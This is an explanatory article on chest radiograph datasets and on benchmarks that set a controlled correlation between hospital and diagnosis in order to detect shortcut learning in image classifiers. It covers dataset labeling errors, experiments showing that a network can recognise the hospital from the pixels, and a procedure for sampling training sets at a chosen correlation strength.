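# Chest X-ray benchmarks with a controlled correlation between hospital and diagnosis

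## Chest X-ray datasets and the problem of shortcuts

Chest X-ray benchmarks with a controlled correlation between hospital and diagnosis are collections of real radiographs that researchers have selected or altered so that something irrelevant to disease, usually the hospital that took the image, predicts the diagnosis to a known degree. Researchers use them to find out what an image classifier has learned. A classifier here is a program that takes a radiograph and estimates the probability of each diagnosis as a number between 0 and 1. If nine in ten of the sick patients in the training data come from one hospital, the classifier can score well by recognising that hospital, but it will then fail wherever the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis.

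Three large public datasets supply much of the material for this work. Each comes from a single American hospital.

### The three datasets

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains radiographs taken over fifteen years at Stanford Hospital's inpatient and outpatient centres. It includes frontal views, taken from the front or back of the chest, and lateral views, taken from the side. *CheXpert Plus* (2024) added the full written reports, patient demographics, and the images in DICOM, the format hospitals use to store scans with their technical data.

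*MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) covers a different kind of patient, people who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The original files are in DICOM format, but most computer vision researchers prefer a lighter one. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) converts the images to JPEG and adjusts the contrast so that all brightness levels occur about equally often in each image. About two thirds of the images are frontal.

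*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) introduced the oldest of the three datasets, originally also called ChestX-ray8. It contained frontal images from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), shrunk to 1024 by 1024 pixels and labelled for eight diseases. The team then extended the dataset to 14 diseases and renamed it ChestX-ray14.

| | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 |
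|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Stanford Hospital, California | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland |
| Years | October 2002 to July 2017 | 2011 to 2016 | 1992 to 2015 (first release) |
| Images | 224,316 | 377,110 | 112,120 |
| Patients | 65,240 | 65,379 | 30,805 |
| Views | frontal and lateral | frontal and lateral | frontal only |
| File format | JPEG; DICOM since 2024 | DICOM and JPEG | bitmap |

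### From written report to label

The labels come from software that searches the reports radiologists wrote during routine care, because paying radiologists to label several hundred thousand images from scratch would cost too much.

The program that Irvin and colleagues built for CheXpert labels reports in three stages. It first searches the "Impression", the short summary in a report, for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled by hand. It then classifies each match as positive, negative or uncertain, using rules about the grammar of the sentence. The program checks for doubt such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) before it checks for negation, because a rule that treats "exclude" as a denial would mark the phrase negative. A match that triggers no rule counts as positive. Finally, the program combines the matches for each observation,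 which is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. An observation that the report never mentions stays blank, and the published counts group the blanks with the negatives.

Twelve of the 14 observations are pathologies. The other two are "Support Devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". The program assigns "No Finding" when it has marked no pathology as positive or uncertain. A patient with this label may therefore still have a pacemaker, or an illness that the summary left out.

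The label "uncertain" covers both cases in which the radiologist was in doubt ("may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema") and cases in which the wording is uninformative, such as "heart size is stable," which fits a normal heart and an enlarged one equally well. Such cases are common. CheXpert has almost twice as many uncertain studies (12.78%) as positive ones (6.78%) for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. A study is one examination with all its images. Anyone who trains a classifier has to decide whether to drop the uncertain cases, count them as positive or negative, or give them their own class. Irvin and colleagues tried several such policies on five diagnoses and found a statistically significant gap between the best and the worst only for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and an enlarged heart.

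MIMIC-CXR uses the same categories and list of phrases as CheXpert, so the two are easy to combine. ChestX-ray14 has its own categories and an older pipeline that discards uncertain mentions along with negated ones, so a suspected pneumonia is labeled as no pneumonia.

Errors enter in two places. The software can misread the report, and the report can differ from what the image shows.

On 1,000 Stanford reports, the CheXpert program made few mistakes in finding mentions and somewhat more in recognising uncertainty. It did worse on reports from Boston. Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist label 687 of these by hand and found a precision of 0.382 for "No Finding", meaning that only about 26 of the roughly 68 reports the software marked this way were marked correctly. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the sample was deliberately rich in disease and contained just 30 reports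 without findings, so false positives had many more chances to occur than true positives. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which the software labelled as pneumonia. *ChexFract* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which keyword matching missed many fractures that radiologists had clearly mentioned.

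Rafferty and Rajan also asked two radiologists to check the labels of 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels in each set. Across both sets, agreement was highest for "No Finding", at 75% to 85%. The lowest average agreement in MIMIC-CXR was on lung cancer (the label "Lung Lesion"), at 15% for one radiologist and 30% for the other. In CheXpert it was on pneumonia, at 35% and 15%. The written reports supported the radiologists in 64 of the 70 cases where they disputed a CheXpert label, which suggests that the labeling software was the main cause of the disagreement. But the sample was small, and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about one image in five, so some of the disagreement reflects how hard these images are to read.

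Better software would not remove the second kind of error. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) found that the labels radiologists took from reports differed from the labels radiologists gave to the images. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) also obtained different counts from people who read the images and people who read the reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner inspected ChestX-ray14 images by eye and found that the share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the documentation stated. Even a classifier that detected every disease perfectly would have some correct answers marked wrong against labels like these.

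### What standard training rewards

Most classifiers learn by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or standard training. For each training image the program outputs a probability p, and a loss function converts it into a penalty: −log p if the label is positive, −log(1 − p) if it is negative. A confident wrong answer costs the most. Training then adjusts the program's internal parameters, over many passes through the data, to make the average penalty as small as possible:

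average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th of n images, yᵢ its label, f the classifier and ℓ the penalty.

This expression does not refer to the lungs, so any pattern of pixels that lowers the average will do, whatever the reason it correlates with the label. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) points out that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the algorithm finds. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) states that standard training will favour an irrelevant feature if it is strongly tied to the label and easier to learn than the relevant one.

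An invented example shows how this can escape notice. Suppose a test set has 100 images, 50 with pneumonia and 50 without. Hospital A supplied 45 of the sick patients and 5 of the healthy ones, and hospital B supplied the rest. Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, is 50% overall but 90% at A and 10% at B. One classifier always recognises the hospital and ignores the lungs, so it gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low score. A second classifier ignores the hospital and judges the lungs. It gives each image one of two scores, high or low, and is right four times out of five in every group.

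| | Images | Correct, hospital classifier | Correct, disease classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, hospital A | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Pneumonia, hospital B | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| No pneumonia, hospital A | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| No pneumonia, hospital B | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| **Accuracy** | | 90% | 80% |
| **AUC** | | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 80% |

Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient's image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy patient's, with ties counted as half. In 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of such pairs, the sick patient is at A and the healthy one is at B, and the hospital classifier ranks these correctly. In another 18%, both patients are at the same hospital and their scores tie, which adds 9 points and brings the AUC to 0.90.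 Both accuracy and AUC are higher for the classifier that cannot detect pneumonia.

Worst-group accuracy leads to the opposite conclusion. It is the lowest accuracy among the four groups formed by splitting the test set by both label and hospital. Computing it requires knowing which hospital each image came from, and the result can depend on very few images. In a group of five, each image accounts for 20 percentage points of the group's accuracy.

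Accuracy is also misleading when a disease is rare. Pneumonia is positive in 2.44% of CheXpert studies, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 98% of the time if uncertain cases counted as negative. Its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance, because it would give every study the same score. The AUC is therefore worth reporting, but a classifier can still score well on it by recognizing the hospital when hospital and diagnosis are correlated.

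The unaltered public datasets contain a milder form of the same imbalance. According to the counts in *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, 33.3% of the frontal training images in MIMIC-CXR are labelled "No Finding", against 8.85% in CheXpert. From these counts, we can calculate that a program that recognised only the hospital would reach an AUC of about 0.67 for that label on the pooled datasets. Such recognition is feasible, since Rafferty and Rajan trained a classifier that told four public datasets apart almost perfectly.

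### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, because it arose by chance or a third variable drives the other two. Bell and Wang surveyed the machine learning literature and found that very few papers apply this test. Researchers tend to ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does harm. For work on several hospitals, the useful criterion is whether it holds on new data. In this sense, a spurious correlation is a link between an image feature and the label that holds in the training data but can change where the model is used.

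A correlation can meet one definition without meeting the other. In an example from Bell and Wang, tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so a statistician would call the correlation between them spurious, but it is stable enough to use for prediction. The correlation between hospital and diagnosis lacks this stability because it depends on which patients are sent to which hospital, and it can disappear when another hospital starts using the software.

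A spurious correlation is a property of a dataset, and a model takes a shortcut when it uses a spuriously correlated feature in place of signs of disease. The usual reference for the term is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many apparently separate failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem. A particular model may barely use even a strong spurious correlation in the data, so only an experiment on the model can show whether it takes the shortcut.

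*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, the template for such experiments. In this dataset of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, while a minority appear against the opposite background. Bird type and background define four groups, and accuracy on the worst group shows whether a model has learned the background. Researchers can use the published scripts to change the backgrounds and the relative sizes of the groups.

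The same design applies to radiographs, with the diagnosis in place of the bird and the hospital in place of the background. When both the disease and the hospital predict the label, an ordinary test set from the same hospitals cannot show whether a model detects the disease or recognises the hospital, because the link between hospital and diagnosis is as strong there as in the training data. Testing at a new hospital is of limited help, because the patients, equipment and labelling may all change at once, and any of these changes could lower performance. Researchers need images in which the hospital suggests one diagnosis and the lungs show another, and they need to control how many such images the model sees during training.

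## How a radiograph reveals its hospital

A benchmark that correlates hospital with diagnosis can expose a shortcut only if a model can tell the hospitals apart. The training labels give only the diagnosis, so the model has to infer the hospital from the pixels.

### Recognising the hospital and the department

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well a network can identify the hospital system a radiograph came from. They used 158,323 frontal images from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The Mount Sinai and Indiana collections also contained lateral views that were not reliably labeled, so the team used a separate network to filter them out. The NIH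 collection has no lateral views, so any left in the data would have been identifiable as not from NIH by the view alone.

The hospital classifier was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional neural network (CNN) with about seven million adjustable parameters. A CNN passes small filters over an image in many layers. The early layers respond to edges and textures, and the later ones respond to larger patterns. This network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Zech and colleagues shrank every radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels, gave the network a final layer with one output per hospital system, and continued the training on radiographs. They kept all images of an NIH or Mount Sinai patient on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the network could not succeed by memorizing patients. Indiana supplied no patient identifiers, so for its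 data they kept the images from each examination together instead.

On the test images, the network correctly identified the hospital system for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH radiographs (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%). It made 48 mistakes in 31,221 images, while always answering "NIH" would have produced more than 9,000. The lower accuracy for Indiana may reflect its smaller number of training examples, roughly 2,700 compared with 78,000 from NIH.

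The same approach worked inside a single hospital. Staff took most Mount Sinai radiographs at the bedside with a portable machine. A second network sorted these portable images by department and got every test image right, 5,805 from the inpatient wards and 449 from the emergency department. The team had to look through the images by hand to find out why. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The hospital's archive also stored the emergency images in inverted greyscale, with air white instead of black, and these images carried distinctive text giving the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner.

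### What the activation maps showed

To find out which parts of an image gave the hospital away, Zech and colleagues made activation maps. The last convolutional layer of the network divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each centred on a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels. In every cell it produces a set of numbers, called activations, that measure how strongly various learned patterns are present there. Normally the network averages each activation over all 49 cells and then weights the averages to get one score per hospital. For the maps, the team skipped the averaging and applied the same weights to each cell separately:

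Y(i, j, h) = Σₖ β(k, h) × X(k, i, j) + β₀(h)

Here X(k, i, j) is the k-th activation in row i and column j, β(k, h) is the weight that connects it to hospital h, and β₀(h) is a constant. The scores for the three hospital systems then become a probability for each cell:

P(NIH | i, j) = exp Y(i, j, NIH) ÷ [exp Y(i, j, NIH) + exp Y(i, j, Mount Sinai) + exp Y(i, j, Indiana)]

The team did this for 100 NIH test images and counted the cells in each image where the predicted probability of NIH was at least 95%. The average was 35.7 of 49 cells, and the counts ranged from 21 to 49.

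The corners contributed most strongly. Nearly every cell pointed to NIH, so Zech and colleagues made a different map to see what stood out in the corners. They subtracted the scores for the other two systems from the NIH score in each cell, and then subtracted the average over the image. In their examples, the laterality token stood out. This is the metal marker, usually an L or an R, that technicians place in the field of view to show the patient's left or right side. Hospitals use different tokens, which the researchers noted made a hospital trivial to identify. They added that "CNNs did not require this indicator", since most of the image contained other traces of its origin.

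### How later papers retell the finding

Accounts of that result often omit its second half. In their survey of spurious correlations, Ye and colleagues write that networks trained to recognise pneumonia "rely on the metal tokens in the chest X-ray scans from different hospitals" and do not learn the features of the disease. They cite Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which mentions the tokens in a sentence of its introduction and cites Zech's team.

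The retelling attributes the finding to the wrong network. The activation maps came from the network trained to identify hospitals, so it is unsurprising that they highlight a hospital's marker. They do not show which parts of an image a pneumonia classifier uses. The retelling also presents the marker as the only clue, when it was one influential clue among others.

The evidence also does not establish that the networks use tokens *in place of* disease. Zech and colleagues concluded that their pneumonia classifiers did not make predictions "exclusively based on underlying pathology", so the classifiers may have used both. A classifier that they trained only on NIH images still reached an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients. Some of that may come from other shortcuts, such as differences between scanners within NIH, but none of it can come from telling NIH apart from Mount Sinai.

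Painting over the corners of every radiograph would not solve the problem, because the token is only part of it.

### Recognition without the token

The activation maps cannot show whether that would work. Each layer of filters widens the area that can influence a cell, so each cell draws on much more of the image than the patch beneath it. A bright token in the corner could therefore raise the score of cells some distance away, which means the 35.7 cells are not independent evidence. The direct test is to remove the token and see whether a network can still identify the source.

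In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) ran a test of this kind on four public datasets: ChestX-ray14 from the NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, which comes from a hospital in Spain. They used an old computer vision task in which a classifier identifies the dataset an image comes from. They drew 100,000 frontal images from each dataset, saved them as JPEGs with the same compression setting, and resized them to the same dimensions. They also standardised each image by subtracting its average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. No patient appeared in both the training and test images.

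They then removed more and more of each image. In one version, they cropped it to a box around the lungs and covered both upper corners with black squares. In another, they kept only the lungs, heart and aorta and blacked out the rest. The last two versions replaced the X-ray with the shapes of 14 anatomical structures, filled in for one and drawn as one-pixel outlines for the other. A separate segmentation network, which marks the pixels belonging to each organ, had located the structures.

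| What the classifier saw | ResNet50 | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung area, upper corners covered | 99.28 | 97.82 | 95.43 |
| Lungs, heart and aorta only | 98.96 | 95.46 | 91.64 |
| Outlines of 14 structures | 88.62 | 86.27 | 61.31 |
| Filled shapes of 14 structures | 86.59 | 85.49 | 68.37 |

The columns show three network designs, the first two of which are CNNs. The values are F1 scores in percent, averaged over the four datasets. For each dataset, F1 combines the share of images assigned to it that belong to it with the share of its images that the classifier finds. Random guessing would score about 25.

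The ResNet50 still identified the hospital almost perfectly with the corners covered and the margins cut off. Larger black squares made hardly any difference (99.25 and 99.15). Compared with the activation maps, these results are much stronger evidence that a network can identify the hospital without the token, although they come from a different network and a partly different set of hospitals.

Shrinking the images did not hide their source either. The ResNet50 scored 97.35 on the lung crops at 64 by 64 pixels and 93.67 at 32 by 32, where no letter would be legible. Randomly altering the images during training also did little to hide the source. Dack and Dai combined 13 kinds of change to brightness and texture, including blurring, with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, and the score on the lung crops fell only to 95.96.

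Two further experiments narrow down what the network was using. When Dack and Dai cut the lung crops into patches and shuffled them, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the texture inside each patch, the score was 97.81. When they shuffled the individual pixels, it dropped to 62.52. Shuffled pixels preserve little more than the mix of bright and dark values, so that mix alone identifies the dataset far more often than chance, and fine-grained texture accounts for most of the rest of the score.

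Dack and Dai conclude that pixel intensity and texture drive the recognition and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The first claim follows from the shuffling, but the second is too strong, because the ResNet50 identified the dataset in most cases from outlines, which have no texture. It may have used the size of each region. Dack and Dai found that, on average, the background took up 39.9% of a CheXpert image but 30.0% of a PadChest image, and the left lung took up 12.2% and 16.8% respectively. Structure seems to be a weaker clue that a network can do without when texture is available. Alternatively, the segmentation network may make different mistakes on different datasets, in which case the outlines would keep some of the difference in image quality that they were meant to remove.

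In frontal images, the X-ray beam can enter from the back, which is usual for patients who can stand, or from the front, which is common at the bedside. The datasets contain different proportions of each, but this cannot fully explain how a classifier tells them apart, because Rafferty and Rajan trained their near-perfect dataset classifier only on images with the beam entering from the back.

In all of these dataset experiments, the classifier may recognise how the files were prepared for release as well as the hospital, because each dataset comes from one hospital and was prepared by one team. The JPEG version of MIMIC-CXR, for instance, has adjusted contrast. Standardising the images does not undo this, because it shifts and stretches the brightness values without changing the shape of their distribution. This makes little difference for a benchmark built from the same public files, since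 a model trained on it has access to both the hospital's traces and those of the release process. It matters when predicting how easily a network would recognise a hospital from images taken straight from its archive. The department experiment at Mount Sinai is more informative for that purpose, because both sets of images came from a single hospital's archive.

### Where the signal comes from

The hospital signal is anything in the pixels that lets a model predict where a radiograph was taken. It has several sources, and neither Zech and colleagues nor Dack and Dai varied them one at a time. Most of the entries below are therefore inferences from what masking and resizing do to an image.

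| Source | Does masking everything outside the lungs and heart remove it? | Does shrinking the image remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Laterality tokens and burnt-in text | Yes, unless they overlap the lungs or heart | Partly: letters become illegible, but a bright block can remain |
| Scanner maker | No: noise and contrast are also present inside the lungs | Partly: fine noise disappears, contrast remains |
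| Inverted greyscale | No | No |
| Contrast processing | No | No |
| Compression | No | Largely, because its traces are small |
| Cropping and positioning | Partly: the margins go, the size and outline of the lungs remain | No |
| Patient mix | Partly: disease and devices inside the chest remain | Partly: only small details disappear |

Some of these have a simple remedy. Software can correct an inverted image if someone has noticed the inversion. Saving all files with the same compression setting, as Dack and Dai did, equalizes the last step but cannot restore detail lost in earlier compression.

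Burnt-in text is lettering that has become part of the image itself, such as the note about portable scanners at Mount Sinai. A token, by contrast, is a metal object that was present when the X-ray was taken, but both can be masked in the same way.

Differences between hospitals' patients also leave clues in the images, and these are hard to remove. Rafferty and Rajan point out that breathing tubes and chest drains are frequently visible in collections with many critically ill patients, and that a model may learn to associate them with particular diagnoses. A mask that leaves the lungs visible won't hide a tube that runs through the chest. The disease itself can also indicate the hospital. Of the images labelled with pneumonia in the NIH and Mount Sinai collections, 91% came from Mount Sinai, so a network can use signs of pneumonia to predict the hospital. To remove this clue, a researcher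 would have to erase the signs of disease or choose patients so that pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals.

However, patient mix cannot explain the near-perfect scores. Both hospitals have young and old patients, with and without pneumonia, so these characteristics can make one hospital more likely but cannot identify the hospital for more than 30,000 images with only a handful of errors. Such high accuracy points to technical differences that affect nearly every image from a hospital.

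### Decodable, encoded and used

Every network described so far that recognised a hospital or dataset was trained to do so. The experiments therefore show that the hospital is *decodable* from a radiograph, meaning that a suitable network can extract it from the pixels. A network trained to find pneumonia might discard this information, keep it without using it, or base its answers on it.

A disease model *encodes* the hospital if someone can identify the hospital from the model's internal activations. The usual test is to freeze the trained model, record the activations in one of its layers for many images, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the hospital from them. Zech and colleagues provide related but weaker evidence. They took the activations from a late layer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. The Mount Sinai images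 formed a largely separate group from those of NIH and Indiana, and the hospital accounted for more of the variation than pneumonia did. But the researchers do not specify which network supplied the activations. If it was the one trained to identify hospitals, the separation would be expected and would not be evidence that a disease model encodes the hospital.

Showing that a model encodes the hospital does not prove that its predictions depend on it. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and an image that was harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the correct label, but in one training set the digit matched the label every time. On test pictures where the halves disagreed, the network's accuracy in the worst group was 0%, so its predictions followed the digit. The team then froze the network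 and fitted a simple classifier to its activations, using data in which digit and label were independent. This classifier identified the bottom half with high accuracy, so the network had encoded the coat or dress even though its predictions did not depend on it. Much less of the information was recoverable when the bottom half showed cars and trucks and the correlation was perfect.

They found the same thing in the Waterbirds photographs. A network trained only on birds against their usual background had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%. It had learned to recognise the birds, so this is an odd paper for the survey to cite on networks that fail to learn the features of a disease.

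To reduce a trained network's reliance on a spurious correlation, Kirichenko and colleagues refit only its last layer, using a small set of images without that correlation. This changes how much weight each feature carries in the final answer, but not what the earlier layers encode. On the standard benchmarks, this matched or outperformed the best existing methods. The networks in these experiments had encoded useful information but neglected it. A network can also neglect spurious information, so a pneumonia classifier could encode the hospital and give it almost no weight.

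How easily a network can recognise where a radiograph was taken does not determine how much that helps predict the diagnosis. Networks could identify both the hospital and the department almost without error, but only the hospital helped much in predicting pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of patients with portable radiographs from the wards had pneumonia, against 32.8% in the emergency department, and 93% of the images came from the wards. A program that recognised the department perfectly and ignored the lungs would reach an AUC of only about 0.51 on these images. Zech and colleagues calculated that one that recognised whether an image came from NIH or Mount Sinai would reach 0.861, because pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai.

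A disease model *uses* the hospital if its predictions change when the hospital signal changes but the signs of disease stay the same. Researchers can test this by altering the signal in the image, or by training several models on data that differ only in how strongly the hospital predicts the disease and comparing their performance. Zech and colleagues took the second approach in the one experiment of theirs that supports the claim that a pneumonia classifier uses the hospital. They resampled patients to vary the difference in pneumonia rates between NIH and Mount Sinai. The larger the difference, the better the models scored on new patients from those two hospitals, with no matching improvement in Indiana.

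## Setting the strength of the correlation

Zech and colleagues resampled patients, which changes how often each hospital appears with each diagnosis but does not alter the images. Benchmarks with a controlled correlation use the same idea.

### The nuisance-varying family

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give the idea a formal statement. They define a "nuisance-varying family", a set of distributions that all have the form

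p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) × p_D(z | y) × p(x | y, z)

Here y is the label (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none) and x is the image. The nuisance z is the variable whose link with the label varies, here the hospital. D identifies the member of the family, such as the training data or a particular test set. Read from left to right, the formula describes drawing a diagnosis, then a hospital given that diagnosis, then an image of a patient with that diagnosis at that hospital.

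Only the middle factor carries the subscript D, so only the link between hospital and label may change. Pneumonia must be equally common in every member of the family. The distribution of images for each combination of label and hospital must also stay the same. For example, images of pneumonia patients at hospital A must have the same distribution in the training and test sets. Resampling meets this condition if the researcher draws at random from a single pool for each combination. The assumption is much less safe for real hospitals, because they replace their scanners and admit different patients over time.

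The requirement that pneumonia be equally common in the training and test data is easier to relax. Puli and colleagues show that a developer who knows how common the disease will be at test time can weight the training images by p_test(y)/p_train(y) and then proceed as before.

*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) uses a similar setup and adds that neither the label nor the nuisance causes the other, so their correlation is also spurious in the statistical sense.

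*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter version, in which the hospital depends only on the label, and the image depends on the hospital and the signs of disease. Pneumonia must therefore look equally severe at both hospitals, apart from differences in how they take the images. The 2021 formula allows one hospital to have sicker pneumonia patients, as long as this difference is the same in the training and test data.

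### One number for the strength

Take two hospitals, A and B, and two equally common classes, and pair pneumonia with A and its absence with B. The correlation strength ρ is the share of each class that comes from its paired hospital:

ρ = P(z = A | y = 1) = P(z = B | y = 0)

Images that follow the pairing are called aligned, and the rest are called conflicting. At ρ = 0.5, each hospital supplies half of each class, so hospital and diagnosis are uncorrelated. At ρ = 1, there are no conflicting images.

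A program that uses only the hospital, like the hospital classifier described earlier, is right on all aligned images and wrong on all conflicting ones. Its accuracy on data like the training set is therefore ρ. A fully reversed test set has the opposite pairing at the same strength, so only a share 1 − ρ of its images follow the training pairing, and the program's accuracy is 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9, accuracy falls from 90% to 10%.

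Networks can behave exactly like this program. Puli, Zhang and colleagues trained one on handwritten 0s and 1s coloured red or green, where the colour matched the label 90% of the time and the digit matched it 75% of the time. With standard training, the network was 90% accurate on held-out data with the same correlation and 10% accurate on the reversed test set. A network that used only the digit would have scored 75% on both.

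To convert ρ into an ordinary correlation coefficient, code hospital A as 1 and B as 0. The product yz equals 1 only for pneumonia images from A, which make up ρ/2 of the dataset. Both variables have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4, so

r = (ρ/2 − 1/2 × 1/2) ÷ 1/4 = 2ρ − 1

A strength of 0.9 is thus a correlation of 0.8, and reversing it gives −0.8.

Papers report the strength of the correlation in different ways, so their values are easy to misread. In an appendix, Puli, Zhang and colleagues use ρ for the share of each class that comes from the *other* hospital, so their training value of 0.1 is ρ = 0.9 in this report. *MIMM-X* (Fay et al., 2025) draws 90% of each class from one value of the nuisance variable, which is ρ = 0.9. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) puts 95% of the images on the diagonal of a two-by-two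 table, which is ρ = 0.95. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of all images in a single cell of such a table. Its 47.5% also means ρ = 0.95, assuming that the opposite cell is equally large.

### Building the dataset

The sampling procedure has six steps.

1. Split the patients, not the images, into training, validation and test groups, so that a model cannot score well by recognising a person.
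2. In the training group, count the images in the four cells formed by label and hospital: n(1,A), n(1,B), n(0,A) and n(0,B).
3. Choose ρ.
4. Find the largest total N that the cells can supply. Each aligned cell has to provide ρN/2 images and each conflicting cell (1 − ρ)N/2. N is therefore the smallest of 2n(1,A)/ρ, 2n(0,B)/ρ, 2n(1,B)/(1 − ρ) and 2n(0,A)/(1 − ρ), rounded down so that every cell gets a whole number.
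5. Draw the required number of images at random from each cell, without replacement, so that no image appears twice.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the validation and test groups, choosing a strength for each.

A training set of 10,000 images at ρ = 0.9 needs 4,500 pneumonia images from hospital A and 500 from hospital B, plus 500 images without pneumonia from A and 4,500 from B. If the pool had only 3,600 pneumonia images from A, the largest possible dataset at the same ρ would have 2 × 3,600 ÷ 0.9 = 8,000 images, even if the pool held more than 16,000 in total.

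| | Pneumonia, A | Pneumonia, B | No pneumonia, A | No pneumonia, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted at ρ = 0.9 | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| Available | 3,600 | 720 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 19,320 |
| Largest set at ρ = 0.9 | 3,600 | 400 | 400 | 3,600 | 8,000 |
| Largest set at ρ = 0.5 | 720 | 720 | 720 | 720 | 2,880 |
| Largest set at ρ = 0.1 | 80 | 720 | 720 | 80 | 1,600 |

The number of pneumonia images from hospital A limits the size of the set at a strength of 0.9, while the number from hospital B limits it at 0.5 and 0.1. Because the three sets differ in size, a researcher who trained one model on each could not tell whether a difference between the models came from the correlation or from the number of images. To compare strengths fairly, all three sets would have to shrink to 1,600 images.

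Pneumonia is much rarer than its absence, so when Puli, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of this kind from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, they discarded healthy images until the classes were equal. Half the patients in such a dataset have pneumonia, so a model trained on it will predict probabilities of pneumonia that are far too high for an ordinary clinic.

The nuisance can also be something other than the hospital. Müller and Berens applied the procedure to frontal images from CheXpert, with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as the diagnosis and the patient's sex as the nuisance. They kept both diagnosis and sex close to 50/50 and split the training and validation images by patient.

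### Accuracy at any test strength

Once a model is trained, two numbers determine its accuracy at every test strength. Let a be its accuracy on aligned images and b its accuracy on conflicting ones, with the pairing as in the training data. A test set of strength ρ' has a share ρ' of aligned images and a share 1 − ρ' of conflicting ones, so

A(ρ') = ρ'a + (1 − ρ')b

This is a straight line from b at ρ' = 0 to a at ρ' = 1. Its slope, a − b, is the drop in accuracy when the hospital is associated with the wrong diagnosis. The formula requires a fixed model, a fixed decision threshold, and images in each cell that come from the same distribution in every test set. The classes must also be equally common. Otherwise, the mix of sick and healthy patients among the aligned images can change, and a changes with it.

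An artificial example in *Nuisances via Negativa* shows how much a single test score can leave out. Each "image" consists of two yes-or-no features. In this report's terms, one is a sign of disease that matches the label 90% of the time, and the other is the hospital, which matches the label with varying probability. Two such features allow 16 possible rules for making a diagnosis, and the paper lists each rule's accuracy at strengths of 0 (b) and 1 (a). The table below shows three of the rules, with the remaining columns calculated from the formula.

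| Answer "pneumonia" if | a | b | ρ' = 0.9 | ρ' = 0.5 | ρ' = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the disease sign is present | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| the image is from hospital A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| both are true | 95% | 45% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

At a correlation strength of 0.9, the three rules are indistinguishable. Of the 16 rules, only the one that relies on the disease sign alone beats chance at both extremes of correlation strength.

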